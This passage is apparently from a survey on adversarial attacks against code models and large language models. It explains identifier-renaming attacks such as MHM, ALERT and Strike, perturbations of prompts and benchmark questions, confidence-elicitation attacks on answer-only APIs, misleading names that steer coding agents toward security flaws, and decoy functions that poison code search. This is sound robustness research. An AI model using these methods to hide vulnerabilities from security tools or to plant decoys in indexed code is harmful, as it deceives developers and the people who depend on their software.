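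Jha and Reddy also calculated CodeBLEU between the original and altered inputs, which gives a rough idea of how much damage to expect in the output. For CodeT5's C# to Java translations, this score was 65.9, so the input lost about 34 points, while the output lost 12. The output lost less than the input in eight of the nine combinations of model and code-to-code task, counting Java to C# translation. The two losses are not strictly comparable because the outputs were imperfect before the attack, but they suggest that the models often ignored or repaired part of the damage. With "audiences revoked canceling" at the start of the function, the translation lost only 5.7 points.

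Some outputs are plainly wrong. The reference summary for one Java function was "Makes sure the fast-path emits in order", but after CodeAttack changed several tokens, the model's summary was "dddddsssss". BLEU falls both when a model fails like this and when it accurately describes the changed code, so the success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the models failed.

### Text attacks that change only names

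Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation*, avoided most of these problems by letting text attacks rename only local variables and function parameters, and only where this doesn't change the program's behaviour. They also call their algorithm CodeAttack, but it is a different method. They compared TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and an attack that, like PWWS, takes its substitutes from WordNet. As a baseline, they replaced randomly chosen names with random words.

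These are the accuracies of four of their eight models on defect detection, a task with two possible answers:

| Model | Before | WordNet | BAE | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.7% | 48.4% | 26.9% | 27.1% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.4% | 39.6% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| CodeGPT | 63.5% | 45.2% | 38.5% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
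| CodeT5 | 63.6% | 48.7% | 31.9% | 27.4% | 26.9% | 26.1% |

TextFooler made CodeBERT fail on about 64% of the functions it had first classified correctly. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the CodeAttack results, because the correct answer can't have changed. However, the models were not very accurate to begin with, so an attacker did not have to overcome much real ability to detect defects.

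Random names worked slightly better than TextFooler's synonyms on all four models. Zeng and colleagues explain that a synonym preserves the meaning of an English sentence, but a program behaves the same whatever its variables are called. Requiring a synonym therefore only reduces the attacker's options. The WordNet attack was the weakest. It made only 27 queries per function on average, compared with 133 for TextFooler, probably because WordNet has few synonyms for typical variable names.

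Choosing the most important names first made little difference. It lowered CodeBERT's accuracy from 22.7% to 21.3%, while trying more random words for each name lowered it to 13.9% but took over four times as many queries. Jha and Reddy, however, found that attacking influential tokens worked better than attacking random ones. They could change any token in the function, including many that hardly affect the output, whereas a short function has only a few variables to rename.

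### Why CodeT5 resisted better than GraphCodeBERT

CodeAttack lowered the score for C# to Java translation by 12 points for CodeT5 and 28 for GraphCodeBERT. Jha and Reddy attribute this difference to pre-training. CodeT5 was trained to recover hidden identifiers from the surrounding code, which may have helped it learn that renaming identifiers doesn't change a program's meaning. GraphCodeBERT was trained to predict links between variables, and an attack that changes one occurrence of a name breaks those links.

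The first half of this explanation has some support. Zeng and colleagues also found CodeT5 relatively robust and suggest a similar reason, that its training to recognise identifiers helps it ignore odd ones. The second half is doubtful. GraphCodeBERT also did badly in their tests, even though renaming a variable throughout a function leaves all its links intact. They also found that in GraphCodeBERT's first layer, about 90% of the attention weight, which indicates how much each input token contributes, went to the code and little to the graph. Since GraphCodeBERT hardly uses the graph, damage to the graph is unlikely to explain its failures.

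CodeT5's advantage also depends on the task. In Java-to-C# translation, CodeAttack succeeded slightly more often against CodeT5 than against GraphCodeBERT (94.8% versus 90.8%), although CodeT5's score fell less. In summarization, which Jha and Reddy did not test with GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 lost more BLEU points than CodeBERT or RoBERTa in all three languages.

Chen and colleagues found almost no difference when they changed only the function name. Averaged over both translation directions, BLEU fell from 82.0 to 78.1 for CodeT5 and from 76.6 to 73.5 for GraphCodeBERT. On summarization, both models lost between 4 and 5 points. Function names mattered much less for classification. Neither model's clone detection score fell, and CodeT5's defect detection accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points.

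### Attacks on the English around the code

Text attacks suit the English that programmers give a code model better than they suit source code. *TABS* (Choi, Kim and Lee, 2022) attacked a CodeBERT model that decides whether an English search query matches a piece of code, with an original accuracy of 98%. Out of 1,000 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 699 and BERT-Attack on 792. BERT-Attack also succeeded on 792 when CodeBERT replaced its ordinary language model as the source of substitutes, so knowledge of code did not help when the words to be replaced were English.

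Choi and colleagues' own attack, TABS, succeeded on 874 queries. It keeps the five best altered queries at each step instead of one, and it tests only the ten candidates closest in meaning to the original word. All these figures are for a minimum sentence similarity of 0.2. Raising the minimum to 0.3 reduced TextFooler's successes to 578 and those of TABS to 751. Choi and colleagues did not have people check the altered queries, and a query with one different word may describe different code.

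When a model's task is to write a program, researchers can run the program instead of comparing it with a reference. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, using Python problems that come with tests. They altered the problem descriptions with changes from the OpenAttack library, among others, and tested larger models such as CodeLlama and Llama 3. Word-level changes caused serious problems, while the models were most robust to sentence-level changes. Tests accept any program that works, but they are only valid here if the altered description still calls for the same program.

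## The ALERT attack and other ways of renaming identifiers in code

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, random variable names reduced model performance slightly more than TextFooler's synonyms did, and the programs still ran exactly as before. One family of attacks makes only this kind of change, renaming identifiers consistently throughout a program. ALERT, from January 2022, is the best known, and most papers on later attacks compare them with it.

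### Why renaming leaves a program's behaviour unchanged

A compiler uses the name of a local variable only to work out which parts of the program refer to the same stored value. Any other name does this equally well. The C function below counts the items in an order that cost more than a limit:

```c
int count_over(Order *order, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < order->size; i++) {
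        if (order->price[i] > limit)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

An attacker can rename "order" to "basket" and "count" to "found":

```c
int count_over(Order *basket, int limit)
{
    int found = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < basket->size; i++) {
        if (basket->price[i] > limit)
            found++;
    }
    return found;
}
```

Both versions return the same number for every order and every limit. The function's own name stays the same because code elsewhere may call it. Other renamings of the first version would break it:

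| Renaming | What happens |
|---|---|
| "count" to "found", but only in the first line that uses it | The later lines refer to a variable that doesn't exist, so the function doesn't compile |
| "count" to "return" | "return" is a reserved word, so the function doesn't compile |
| "count" to "limit" | Two variables in the same scope have the same name, so the function doesn't compile |
| "size" to "length" | "size" is a field of the Order type, which other code defines, so the function doesn't compile |
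| "count" to "i" | The function compiles but always returns 0 |

The last error is the hardest to notice. The loop has its own variable called "i", which exists only inside the loop and hides the outer "i" there. The line that should count an expensive item now moves the loop forward instead, so the outer "i" never changes. Attacks avoid this by using only names that don't already occur in the program.

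Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, define a valid adversarial example for code in terms of behaviour. If $V$ is the set of programs that obey the language's rules, and $R_x(i)$ is the output of program $x$ on input $i$, then an altered program $\hat{x}$ must satisfy:

$$\hat{x} \in V, \qquad R_{\hat{x}}(i) = R_x(i)\ \text{ for every legal input } i, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq Y$$

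Prose has no counterpart to the middle condition, so the text attacks needed human judges. No general method can check whether two arbitrary programs behave the same, but an attacker who follows the naming rules doesn't need to check, because correct renaming preserves behavior. There are a few exceptions. In Python, for example, other code can pass a value to a function by the parameter's name, and renaming the parameter breaks that call.

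### MHM and random names

Zhang and colleagues' attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), needs only the model's confidence scores, whereas an earlier attack from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) uses the model's gradient to choose changes that preserve the code's behaviour.

In each round, MHM picks a random variable or function that the program defines and a random new name from the other programs in the dataset. It makes no attempt to find a similar name. If the model's confidence in the correct label is $F_Y(x)$ before the change and $F_Y(x')$ after it, MHM accepts the change with this probability:

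$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - F_Y(x')}{1 - F_Y(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.90. A new name that lowers it to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.20/0.10, or 2, so MHM always accepts it. A name that raises it to 0.95 gives 0.05/0.10, so MHM accepts it half the time. Accepting some unhelpful changes lets the attack reach combinations that a greedy search would never try.

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on C and C++ programs, where the model must identify which of 104 programming exercises a program solves. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM and on 92.1% against ASTNN, a network that reads a program's syntax tree. ASTNN was more accurate before the attack (98.2% versus 92.9%), so higher accuracy did not make it more robust. For comparison, they ran Alzantot and colleagues' genetic text attack on the LSTM. That attack changed the model's answer for 92.5% of programs, but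 only 11.1% of the altered programs were valid code, so its true success rate was 10.3%.

### How ALERT finds natural names

MHM's names can look absurd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-line C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. MHM renamed the function's parameter from "buffer" to "qmp_async_cmd_handler", while ALERT, the paper's own attack, renamed it to "queue". Both changes fooled a fine-tuned CodeBERT, but only the second would look natural to a programmer. The paper cites a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of proposed changes failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions.

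ALERT gets its candidate names from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, whichever the target model was built on:

1. It splits a name into tokens. For example, "index2dict" becomes "index", "2" and "dict".
2. The pre-trained model proposes replacements for each token from the surrounding code, and ALERT combines them into 60 candidate names for each place where the variable occurs.
3. It puts each candidate into the code and compares the embeddings of its tokens with those of the original name. The 30 candidates with the highest cosine similarity remain.
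4. It pools the candidates from all the places where the variable occurs, and removes reserved words and anything else that the language does not allow as a name.

ALERT renames only local variables, skips any that share a name with a field, and never introduces a name already in the code.

To decide which variable to rename first, it replaces one occurrence at a time with an "unknown" token and adds up the falls in confidence:

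$$\mathrm{OIS}_{var} = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{pos}(var)} \big[F_Y(c) - F_Y(c^*_{-i})\big]$$

Here $c$ is the original code and $c^*_{-i}$ is the code with occurrence $i$ hidden. In the function above, "i" occurs four times and "limit" twice. If hiding each occurrence of "i" lowers the confidence by 0.02 and hiding each occurrence of "limit" lowers it by 0.03, "i" scores 0.08 and "limit" scores 0.06. A variable can therefore rank first because it occurs often, even if each occurrence has little effect.

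ALERT then searches greedily, as most of the text attacks do. If no combination of names has worked by the last variable, it starts a genetic algorithm from the results of the greedy search. Each member of the first generation changes a single variable to the best name found for it. One might rename only "order" to "basket", and another only "count" to "found". The algorithm then combines pairs of members, so that a new version might contain both changes, or swaps in a random candidate name. It keeps the versions that lower the model's confidence most.

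### ALERT's success rates

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, which they call vulnerability prediction, and on clone detection. They added authorship attribution, in which the model must name the programmer who wrote a Python file for a coding competition. The table also shows MHM, which they restricted to ALERT's candidate names to make the comparison fair:

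| Target and task | Accuracy before | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability | 63.76% | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT, clones | 96.97% | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 90.35% | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability | 63.65% | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 97.36% | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
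| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 89.48% | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

The greedy search accounts for most of the successful attacks, and the genetic algorithm adds 1 to 15 points. With the greedy search alone, ALERT made 83% fewer queries than MHM, and with both stages it made 50% fewer.

Attack success rates on vulnerability detection are the highest for both models but the least informative, because the models were only 64% accurate before the attack, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Clone detection is a better test, and GraphCodeBERT resisted nearly all the attacks on that task. The authorship figures match 39 and 67 successes out of 109 files, and because the sample is so small, each rate could be off by about nine percentage points.

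For the user study, Yang and colleagues took 100 short C functions that all the attacks had succeeded on. Four programmers saw each original beside its altered versions, with the changed names highlighted, and rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4. MHM's averaged 1.86 with its own random names, but only slightly less than ALERT's when it used ALERT's candidates. The naturalness therefore comes from the list of candidates and not from the search. (The paper's introduction gives 2.18 for MHM instead of 1.86.)

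The statement combines two questions, since a name can look natural and still change what a reader thinks the variable is for, as "queue" arguably does for a buffer.

### Five attacks on the same models

Du, Wen and colleagues compared five attacks in November 2023 in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*. Their targets were CodeBERT, CodeGPT, which generates code from left to right, and PLBART, which, like CodeT5, turns one sequence into another. Besides MHM and ALERT, they ran:

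- WIR-Random, which renames the most important variables first but picks the new names at random
- ACCENT, which picks names with similar embeddings
- StyleTransfer, which keeps the names and rewrites statements, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop

These are success rates averaged over the three models:

| Attack | Clones | Vulnerability | Summarization | Queries | Minutes per program |
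|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 446 | 14.7 |

ALERT beat MHM in every row of Yang and colleagues' table, but in Du and colleagues' tests MHM succeeded nearly three times as often as ALERT. The difference is that Du and colleagues let MHM use random names again, rather than ALERT's. Both studies attacked CodeBERT on the same clone-detection dataset, where MHM succeeded on 20% of examples with ALERT's names and 47% with random ones. The teams fine-tuned their models separately, but this gap is much larger than any difference between the search methods in Yang and colleagues' tests.

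Du and colleagues found that the attacks with the highest success rates produced code less similar to the original. They suggest that random names may work because the resulting programs are unlike any in the training data.

Du and colleagues measured a 4.2% success rate for ALERT against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, compared with 53.6% in ALERT's own paper, which used a different dataset. Du and colleagues' model was 98.7% accurate on its test programs before the attack, which supports the suspicion that ALERT's earlier success owed much to a weak target model.

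The summarization results, by contrast, may overstate the attack's success. An attack counts as successful when the BLEU score falls to 0, which happens when the summary and the reference share no run of four words. The models averaged only 15 to 19 out of 100 before the attack, and a correct summary in different words can also score 0.

Du and colleagues also measured which kinds of statement are most vulnerable to renaming. They used MHM to rename at most three identifiers in one kind of statement. For clone detection, "for" statements were the most vulnerable (26% success) and "return" statements the least (11%). For vulnerability detection, "if" statements were the most vulnerable, perhaps because programmers use them to check unsafe input. For summarization, renaming the function and its parameters succeeded 89% of the time, and no other kind of statement exceeded 36%.

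They built these priorities into a new attack, BeamAttack. Like ALERT, it takes its replacement names from CodeBERT, but it keeps several partly altered programs at each step. BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT in all 18 comparisons. On clone detection with CodeBERT, for example, its success rate was 22%, compared with 14% for ALERT. It also used fewer queries, averaging 1,690 compared with ALERT's 1,920.

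### Which part of the attack matters most

A renaming attack needs candidate names, an order in which to rename the variables, and a search method. Published attacks usually differ in all three. In March 2025, Wen, Hu and colleagues varied each one separately in attacks on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 (*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*). They used ALERT's three tasks and a fourth, in which the model identifies which of 250 exercises a Java program solves. In one example, renaming "count" to "nil" was enough to make the model confuse two exercises about halving numbers.

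One study compared three sources of new names for identifiers. The first generates random strings of letters. The second, used by ALERT, ranks a language model's proposals by their similarity to the old name. The third, the study's own, ranks the proposals by how similar the whole program remains to the original. Three developers rated how unnatural the results looked, and their ratings were converted to percentages.

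| Source of names | Greedy: success / queries | Genetic: success / queries | Judged unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 45.7% / 6,112 | 53.2% / 128,656 | 97% to 100% |
| Similar to the old name (ALERT) | 45.1% / 24,916 | 49.3% / 155,205 | 6% to 10% |
| Similar whole program | 51.0% / 34,353 | 53.5% / 151,979 | 21% to 35% |

The source of replacement names had the largest effect in individual tests. The widest gap was 42.92 points, between random strings and whole-program similarity on authorship attribution. That gap is misleading because it comes from the search rules of Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack, which limit how much the code may differ from the original and probably rejected most random strings. With greedy search, the averages differ by about six points. Some of that difference may arise because the whole-program method kept 90 candidates per variable, while ALERT's kept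 30.

Switching from greedy to genetic search with ALERT's names raised the success rate by four points but took six times as many queries. The order of the variables made the least difference. Recalculating their importance after every change raised the success rate by at most two points over a random order, and the most thorough version needed about three times as many queries as ranking the variables once. Yoo and colleagues had found much the same for PWWS with WordNet synonyms.

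(The query counts are only comparable within this study. With 30 candidates for each of ten variables, a simple greedy search should need a few hundred queries, not 25,000, so Wen and colleagues must count them differently from Du and colleagues.)

ALERT's two-stage search averaged 47.8%, slightly less than the genetic algorithm alone. Starting from the greedy search's results may keep the genetic algorithm close to names that have already failed. Running two searches independently worked better, and the best pair combined the genetic algorithm with RNNS, which ranks variables by trying a fixed set of names on each. This pair averaged 61.4% with the whole-program names, while ALERT's search averaged 53.4% with the same names.

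On clone detection, MHM succeeded on only 3.7% of examples when it used random strings, while Du and colleagues' version, which used names from real programs, succeeded on 45.6%. Both studies used data from BigCloneBench, although not all the same models. A likely reason for the gap is that a name from another program suggests what that program does, while a string such as "IXSfZ" has no meaning. If so, real names chosen at random fool models partly by misleading them, not just by being unfamiliar.

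### Strike adds changes to the program's structure

Besides renaming identifiers, an attacker can insert dead code, meaning lines that don't affect the program's result. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for code patterns that strongly influence a model's answer and inserted them as dead code. On authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, this attack succeeded on 84.1% of files, compared with 61.5% for ALERT.

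*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin et al., September 2026) combines both kinds of change in an attack called Strike. The first stage splits the program into blocks and prompts a large language model, OpenChat-3.5 by default, for ten rewrites of one block at a time. The prompts request added dead code first, then different forms of loops and conditions, and finally a new order for statements that don't depend on each other. A parser discards rewrites with syntax errors. Strike tries the rewrites closest to the original and stops as soon as the attacked model makes a mistake.

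If the structural changes fail, the second stage renames identifiers in the best version so far. It samples 256 programs from a public dataset, keeps the 32 least similar to the program under attack and collects their identifiers. For each variable, it tries the 30 collected names most similar to the old one, so the new names come from very different programs but still look plausible.

Duan and colleagues tested CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. One of the rival attacks was CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), which borrows both structures and names from programs with a different label. Another, ITGen, uses the results of earlier queries to choose which names to try next. These are the average success rates:

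| Attack | Clones | Vulnerability | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.5% | 98.5% | 73.5% |
| CODA | 24.6% | 93.3% | not applicable |
| ITGen | 20.7% | not tested | not tested |
| ALERT | 17.9% | 61.1% | 48.4% |
| BeamAttack | 14.2% | not tested | 37.3% |

Strike averaged 906 queries per example against CodeBERT for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarization. It also sent about four or five requests per program to the language model that generates the rewrites. CODA and ITGen needed fewer queries than Strike for clone detection, and ALERT needed fewer for vulnerability detection.

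Renaming still contributed more to Strike's success than the structural changes did. Averaged over the three tasks, Strike's success rate against CodeBERT was 77.0%, compared with 63.0% without the structural changes and 28.9% without the renaming. The order was the same for the other two models.

A language model can make mistakes when it rewrites code, so Strike's changes need more checking than simple renaming does. Duan and colleagues' automatic checks passed 99.6% of the renamings but only 92.6% of the rewritten loops and conditions. For vulnerability detection, they also put the altered functions back into their original files and ran them, which was possible in about 88% of cases. More than 98% of these functions behaved as before, and when only those were counted, Strike's success rate was 96% to 98%.

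Two problems limit what the vulnerability results show. The target models were only 64% to 65% accurate before the attack, and the description of the data is doubtful. Duan and colleagues say it comes from Juliet, a suite of test programs with known flaws, but the training and test sets are exactly the same size as those Yang and colleagues took from the Devign data, and CodeBERT's accuracy is again 63.76%. One of the descriptions may be wrong, which would matter for the check that ran the programs.

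Strike also succeeded on 99.96% of examples against Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, but that model's accuracy on the task was only about 62%. The clone results are more informative, since all three targets were over 96% accurate. The strongest of these attacks failed on almost two-thirds of the clone examples.

### When a misleading name is a fair test

Programmers rely on names too. Someone who read Chen and colleagues' "max" function under its new name, "sum", might also expect it to add, so a model's making that mistake doesn't clearly show a weakness specific to models. None of the studies above tested programmers on the models' tasks using the renamed code. Their human judges rated only how natural or similar the code looked, so the studies don't show how often people would also be fooled.

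Whether renaming identifiers changes the correct answer depends on the task. Two functions that do the same thing still do so after renaming, and a function with a security flaw still has it. A model whose answer changes in either case has made a mistake, regardless of how a person would answer.

Authorship attribution is different because names are part of a programmer's style. If a programmer always calls a counter "cnt", a model is right to use that as evidence, and renaming the variable removes it. The original programmer still wrote most of the file, but someone else chose the new name. An attack on this task shows that a person can disguise their code, but it does not show that the model misunderstood anything.

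Renaming attacks are hardest to judge on code summarization, because a summary should say what a function is for, and the function's name is often the best statement of that. Du and colleagues cite an objection from the ACCENT paper that a function with very different names arguably deserves a different summary. This objection applies especially to the 89% success rate for renaming a function and its parameters, because that attack removes or falsifies information that the summary should contain.

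The right test also depends on the model's purpose. A tool that helps colleagues find their way around honestly written code can reasonably rely on names, and ALERT's natural substitutes test it better than MHM's random ones. A tool that looks for security flaws has to work on code whose author may want to hide them. That author can easily name an unchecked input "checked_input", so a deliberately false name is a realistic test for such a tool.

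Neutral and false names also test different abilities, since a model must understand the code without help from a neutral name but rely on the code despite a false one. *NameTrap* (2026) compares the two in attacks that use variable names to steer AI coding agents towards security flaws. Averaged over six agents, the attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with neutral names, 11.8% with random names, and 31.1% with names chosen to mislead.

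## Word-level changes against large language models

A fine-tuned BERT does one task and returns a confidence score for every label. A large language model usually does the same task from a written instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and answers in words. These differences affect what an attacker can see, how much each query costs, and which text the attacker can alter.

Researchers first adapted the older attacks. AdvGLUE (2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and used human judges to check the altered versions. PromptRobust (2023) applied attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger to the instruction instead of the text to be judged. A bad instruction can spoil every answer that depends on it, but an outsider can rarely change it. A spammer, for example, writes the message but not the spam filter's instruction. Tests on altered instructions therefore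 mostly show how much a developer's own typing errors and choice of wording affect the model's answers.

### When the model returns only an answer

Companies that sell access to a model often return only the text it generates, without the confidence scores that attackers usually need to rank words by importance. In the six-word review from the first section, no single deletion lowered the confidence in "positive" below 0.56. An attacker who saw only the label would have seen "positive" every time and given all six words a score of zero.

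Hard-label attacks need only the model's predicted label. They first replace enough words to change that label, then gradually bring the text closer to the original, checking at each step that the model still misclassifies it. This takes many queries, which is a problem if the service limits them.

*Confidence Elicitation* describes a different approach, which is to ask the model how sure it is. For a film review or news article, the attacker asks for 20 guesses at the label, then asks the model to rate its confidence in each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". The ratings are worth 1 to 5 points. If $\alpha_c$ is the total for label $c$, including a small starting value, the estimated confidence in that label is its share of all the points:

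$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

The attack estimates the model's confidence in a label as that label's share of the points, so 60 of 80 points gives 0.75. It selects up to five words at random, tries their neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps substitutes that lower this estimate. Testing each candidate takes two calls to the model, one for the guesses and one for the ratings. In tests on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the attack still succeeded more often and with fewer queries than SSPAttack, the best earlier hard-label method.

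### Running the attack or reusing examples

Attacks on a large language model usually work in one of two ways. Some run the whole search on the model itself, which finds that model's own weak points but can take hundreds or thousands of queries per text. Others create the examples on a smaller model and send only the finished texts to the large one. This needs far fewer queries, but a low success rate is then weak evidence that the large model is robust, because the search did not look for that model's weaknesses.

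Attacks can differ enormously in how many calls they make to the target model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, adapted Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack to a commercial code search model. The adapted attack made about 10.8 million calls for 1,000 pairs of query and code. The paper's own attack, which prepared its examples on a small model, made 1,000 calls and was about five times as effective.

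Many recent studies instead make one fixed change to every input, such as renaming all the variables, and compare the average score before and after. The drop in score is not comparable with an attack's success rate, because an attack tries many versions of each input and keeps the most damaging one.

### Classification and question answering

*From Insight to Exploit* tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. One of the attacks, PromptAttack, has a language model paraphrase the text or make small edits such as typos, extra characters and synonyms. The attack fooled the detector on none of the texts in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and on about 1% of the texts in the other three.

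PromptAttack makes these edits without guidance from the target, so the low figures don't show that a TextFooler-style search would fail. Guidance made a large difference in the same study. When the attacking model received an explanation of the detector's answer and rewrote the text over up to eight rounds, it succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o. But these rewrites went far beyond changing a few words, and a language model judged whether they kept the meaning.

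Guided word-level search does work on smaller prompted models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran BAE and DeepWordBug on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the models' probabilities for answers A to D to guide the search. The attacks could change the question and the instruction, but not the answer options.

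| Model attacked | Accuracy before | After BAE | After DeepWordBug | Points the other two models lost on BAE's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% | 8 and 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% | 6 and 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% | 6 and 5 |

(Another table in the paper gives Qwen2-7B's loss under BAE as only 5 points. This looks like a copying mistake, because it repeats the figures for Qwen2-7B when Llama-3.1-8B was the target.)

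BAE's calculated success rates against these prompted models are 20% to 30%. Hauser and colleagues measured 14% and 32% for BAE against fine-tuned BERT models, so the prompted models were not clearly more robust, although the tasks were very different.

BAE often changes the meaning of a text, so the correct answers to some of the altered questions may have changed. Most probably did not, since the other two models lost much less on the same questions (last column). As a rough check, Dubrovsky and colleagues also ran a version that accepted a change only if the comparison models still answered correctly. With this rule, Mistral-7B lost 13 points instead of 12. In a separate test that used smaller Llama models for comparison, the rule reduced the loss for an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 17 points to 10. Lan and colleagues' check on the Jev model removed far more, over nine-tenths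 of TextFooler's successes on MMLU.

These attacks can also change which model looks best. Qwen2-7B scored highest of the three models before the attack, but on the questions that BAE had altered to fool Qwen2-7B, it scored 52% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 60%.

### Altered programming tasks

Liu and colleagues tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters and found word-level changes more harmful than changes to whole sentences or statements. They altered each problem in two collections, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974), once with each method.

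The results for Llama-3-8B, the strongest of the six models, don't clearly support the paper's conclusion. Word-level changes to the code in the prompt made it fail a median of 1.8% of the HumanEval problems it had previously solved, compared with 0.9% for both character-level and statement-level changes. On MBPP, word-level changes did the least damage, at 0.2%. The most harmful single change on both benchmarks was inserting dead code, a statement-level change, which made the model fail 22% of the problems it had solved on HumanEval and 29% on MBPP.

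Changes to the English description did more damage, but not consistently. This is the share of previously solved problems that Llama-3-8B lost:

| Change to the description | Software | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (words) | OpenAttack | 1% | 45% |
| TextBugger (words and letters) | OpenAttack | 1% | 45% |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | OpenAttack | 3% | 44% |
| Synonyms | ReCode | 17% | 8% |
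| Random typing errors | ReCode | 5% | 5% |
| Translation into another language and back | ReCode | 15% | 0% |

On MBPP, the drop in performance depends more on which software makes the changes than on whether they affect characters, words or sentences. OpenAttack's word-level and character-level attacks were equally harmful, and both did far more damage than similar changes from ReCode, a collection of altered programming problems. OpenAttack supplied half of the word-level methods, one in five of the character-level methods and none of the sentence-level ones, so the word-level average was likely to look worst. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 381 altered problems by hand and found that OpenAttack's changes sometimes damaged the meaning.

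### Misleading names in code

Renaming avoids that problem because it doesn't change what the program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave prompted models the same functions under different names. Some versions used neutral placeholders such as "var0", and others used names from an unrelated function. The model then had to choose between the correct description and the unrelated function's description.

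| Model | Original names | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models did this task almost perfectly without meaningful names, but false names led them to the wrong description for 21% to 27% of the functions. They could evidently identify what the code did, but often relied on the names instead. *NameTrap* found a similar gap between coding agents' performance with neutral names and with false ones.

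Neutral placeholder names lowered these three models' scores by 5 to 9 points when the model saw only one description and had to decide whether it matched. The correct description and the original names often share words, so removing the names removes evidence of a match.

False names made little difference when the surrounding code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues tested this by asking three models for a variable's type, such as a number or a list. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between -3.2 and +2.2 points. This was a milder test, however, because all the other names stayed the same.

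Those models date from 2024. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer ones on CRUXEval, where the model must predict what a short Python function returns for a given input. They replaced the names in the code with randomly chosen common names from 50 popular Python projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.4% and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2% to 93.9%. Most of the 11 smaller open models they tested also lost only a few points.

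GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, but the name changes may not be the cause. Its accuracy also fell to 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues restructured the code and kept the names, and to 79.6% when they changed only the input values. It fell to 76.2% on the original programs and inputs when they reworded the prompt to mention types and errors. GPT-5.2 did much worse whenever the test differed from the published version, possibly because it had memorised the published answers or because something else differed between the runs. The researchers traced part of the drop under the new prompt to GPT-5.2 predicting errors that did not occur, but they could not explain the rest.

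False names can also persist in a model's own output. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the model kept wrong but plausible names when it turned deliberately obscured code back into readable code.

### Decoys in code search

A code search tool usually converts every function into a vector in advance. When a programmer types a query, the tool converts the query too and lists the functions with the most similar vectors. The attack by Wang, Huang and colleagues renames identifiers in an irrelevant function so that it ranks high for a chosen query. An attacker could publish the function in an open-source project that the tool indexes.

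The attack uses gradients from CodeT5+, a small model that the attacker can run. For each token $t$ in a name, it chooses the replacement $t'$ with the highest value of:

$$(e_{t'} - e_t)^\top \sum_i g_i \;+\; 0.1\,\max_{q}\; e_q^\top e_{t'}$$

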